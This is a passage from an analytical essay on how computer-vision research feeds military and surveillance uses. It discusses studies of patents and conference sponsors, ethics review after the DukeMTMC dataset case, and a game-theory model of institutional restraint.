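Hosting sites could help more by keeping records than by removing files. Casper and colleagues list model provenance and forensics, which trace where a model came from and where it goes, among five areas of technical work that open models need. Hosting sites already compute a digital fingerprint for many of the large files they store. If they kept these fingerprints permanently, even for deleted models, investigators could check within minutes whether software copied from a recovered drone contained a published model.

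A fingerprint would identify only unmodified copies of a model, because fine-tuning changes it. This method also depends on the record remaining available. Meta shut down Papers With Code, a website that tracked machine-learning benchmarks, in 2025, after Luccioni and colleagues had recommended it for checking which datasets their creators had withdrawn.

### Conferences and sponsors

Vision researchers publish mainly at three conferences: CVPR, which is almost always held in the United States; ICCV, which moves between continents; and ECCV, the European conference. A career in the field depends heavily on getting papers into them, so researchers have a strong incentive to follow their rules.

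#### Papers and patents

In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues linked CVPR papers to later patents that cited them. They read a sample of both closely and used the patterns they found to analyse the full collection across three decades. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In the study's 2023 preprint, 90% of the papers and patents they read described technology that extracts data about people, and 68% concerned human bodies or body parts. The researchers also found that authors often call people "objects", which makes it easy to overlook that the targets are human.

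The numbers overstate the link between these papers and harm. The category "extracts data about people" covers both a camera that stops a lorry from hitting a cyclist and one that follows a protester. Companies patent many things they never build, and a patent that cites a paper might have been possible without it. The study does show that finding and following people is a central subject of vision research, not a specialism of a few companies, so a conference that wanted to discourage this work would be asking many of its own members to change their research.

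#### Who pays

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, collected the sponsor lists of 36 meetings of the three conferences between 2004 and 2024, which had 1,402 entries in all. After merging duplicates and removing universities, publishers and the like, they had 469 companies and research institutes. For each one, they read its website, searched the web and checked six public databases of arms and surveillance firms.

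Of the sponsors, 136 (29%) were found to have military ties and another 70 (15%) surveillance ties, or 44% together. About 30% of the companies with such ties did not advertise them. Among sponsors whose business is labelling data, 79% had such ties, mostly through defence and police contracts.

The 44% figure counts companies that do any military or surveillance business. It does not show that anything from the conference ended up in a weapon, and Garcia and Katirai say that their data can't establish cause. A large cloud company with one defence contract counts the same as a missile maker, so they also recorded how central military or surveillance work is to each company's business. One of them did most of the labelling, and the sources were mainly in English, so the figure probably misses some ties in other countries.

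CVPR had few sponsors from 2009 to 2011, and more than 78% of them had military ties. That proportion fell as consumer technology companies began sponsoring the conference.

A conference that refused all military sponsors would turn away money given for very different purposes. AnyVision, an Israeli facial-recognition company whose clients include the Israeli authorities, put up the prize money for a 2020 contest to make face recognition fairer across gender and skin colour. The contest drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 entries, and better accuracy on darker-skinned faces was useful to a company whose systems are used to watch Palestinians. A NATO science programme, by contrast, funded research on finding landmines, including a project that used drones to spot where trained honeybees gathered over explosives. Publishing what each sponsor does would take little effort and let researchers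 decide for themselves whom to work with.

#### Ethics review

*Data-Driven but Privacy-Conscious* (2023) notes that NeurIPS in 2021 and CVPR in 2022 required authors to discuss the ethics of new datasets. It also proposes avoiding the consent problem by keeping the real street scene but replacing each pedestrian with a computer-generated body. The paper uses this method instead of fully artificial footage because trackers trained on artificial scenes still need real video to perform well.

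The Duke case shows the limits of ethics review. The university's board approved the filming, but the researchers broke its conditions, and nobody acted until outsiders published what had happened. Conference review also has a gap, because the 2021 and 2022 rules cover new datasets and most of the trouble with DukeMTMC came from reusing an old one. In their first account of the problem, Peng and colleagues suggested that authors list and justify every dataset in a paper and that journals refuse work on withdrawn ones. A conference could enforce such a refusal by keeping a short list of withdrawn datasets and searching submissions for their names.

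Review boards are much better at protecting the people in the images than people whom a weapon using the detector might later target. They can ask whether pedestrians agreed to be filmed, but they can't predict which of a detector's thousands of uses will matter in five years.

### Whether restraint moves the work elsewhere

The usual objection to all these practices is that less scrupulous people will do the work instead. Google's part in Maven, the American military's computer-vision system, is the clearest example of this. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, and the company let the contract lapse. Other companies, notably Palantir, took over the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

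Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, put the objection into a small mathematical model. Each institution chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1, and its rivals' average level is R. Its payoff is

0.8 × (1 − r) × R + 0.3 × r − 0.6 × r².

In this model, an institution's payoff depends on the military money it can win, the good reputation that restraint brings, and the cost of restraint. The military money grows as rivals hold back and shrinks as the institution itself holds back. Its best level of restraint is r = (0.3 − 0.8R) / 1.2, where R is its rivals' level. It chooses 0.25 if its rivals show no restraint, 0.15 if they choose 0.15, and none if they reach 0.375. All institutions therefore settle at 0.15, and when one becomes more careful, the others have a reason to become less so.

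The numbers are invented, so the 0.15 means nothing by itself. The mechanism is believable for defence contracts, where one company can take the money another refuses. It fits open detectors less well, because nobody gains a similar reward when Redmon stops publishing. Others continue the work because they already wanted to do it.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint has to become binding. They propose that universities, funders and conferences create committees that can veto the military transfer of research, with agreed triggers, appeals and protection for staff who object. The veto works in their model, but only because they assume that it produces whatever restraint the committee sets.

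The proposed veto would cover transfer and deployment but not publication, which is a sensible limit for academic freedom. However, publishing a downloadable detector also transfers it to anyone who downloads it. A committee could stop a university from adapting a tracker for an arms company, which would deprive the company of some expert help, but it would have no say over an army that downloaded the same tracker.

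Conference rules would not push all of this work elsewhere. Chinese, American and European researchers submit papers to the same three conferences, so a rule at CVPR reaches more of the field than any one country's export law. After DukeMTMC, some researchers voluntarily checked their sources and withheld their weights. Conferences can influence only people who want to publish, which includes some military universities but not drone workshops.
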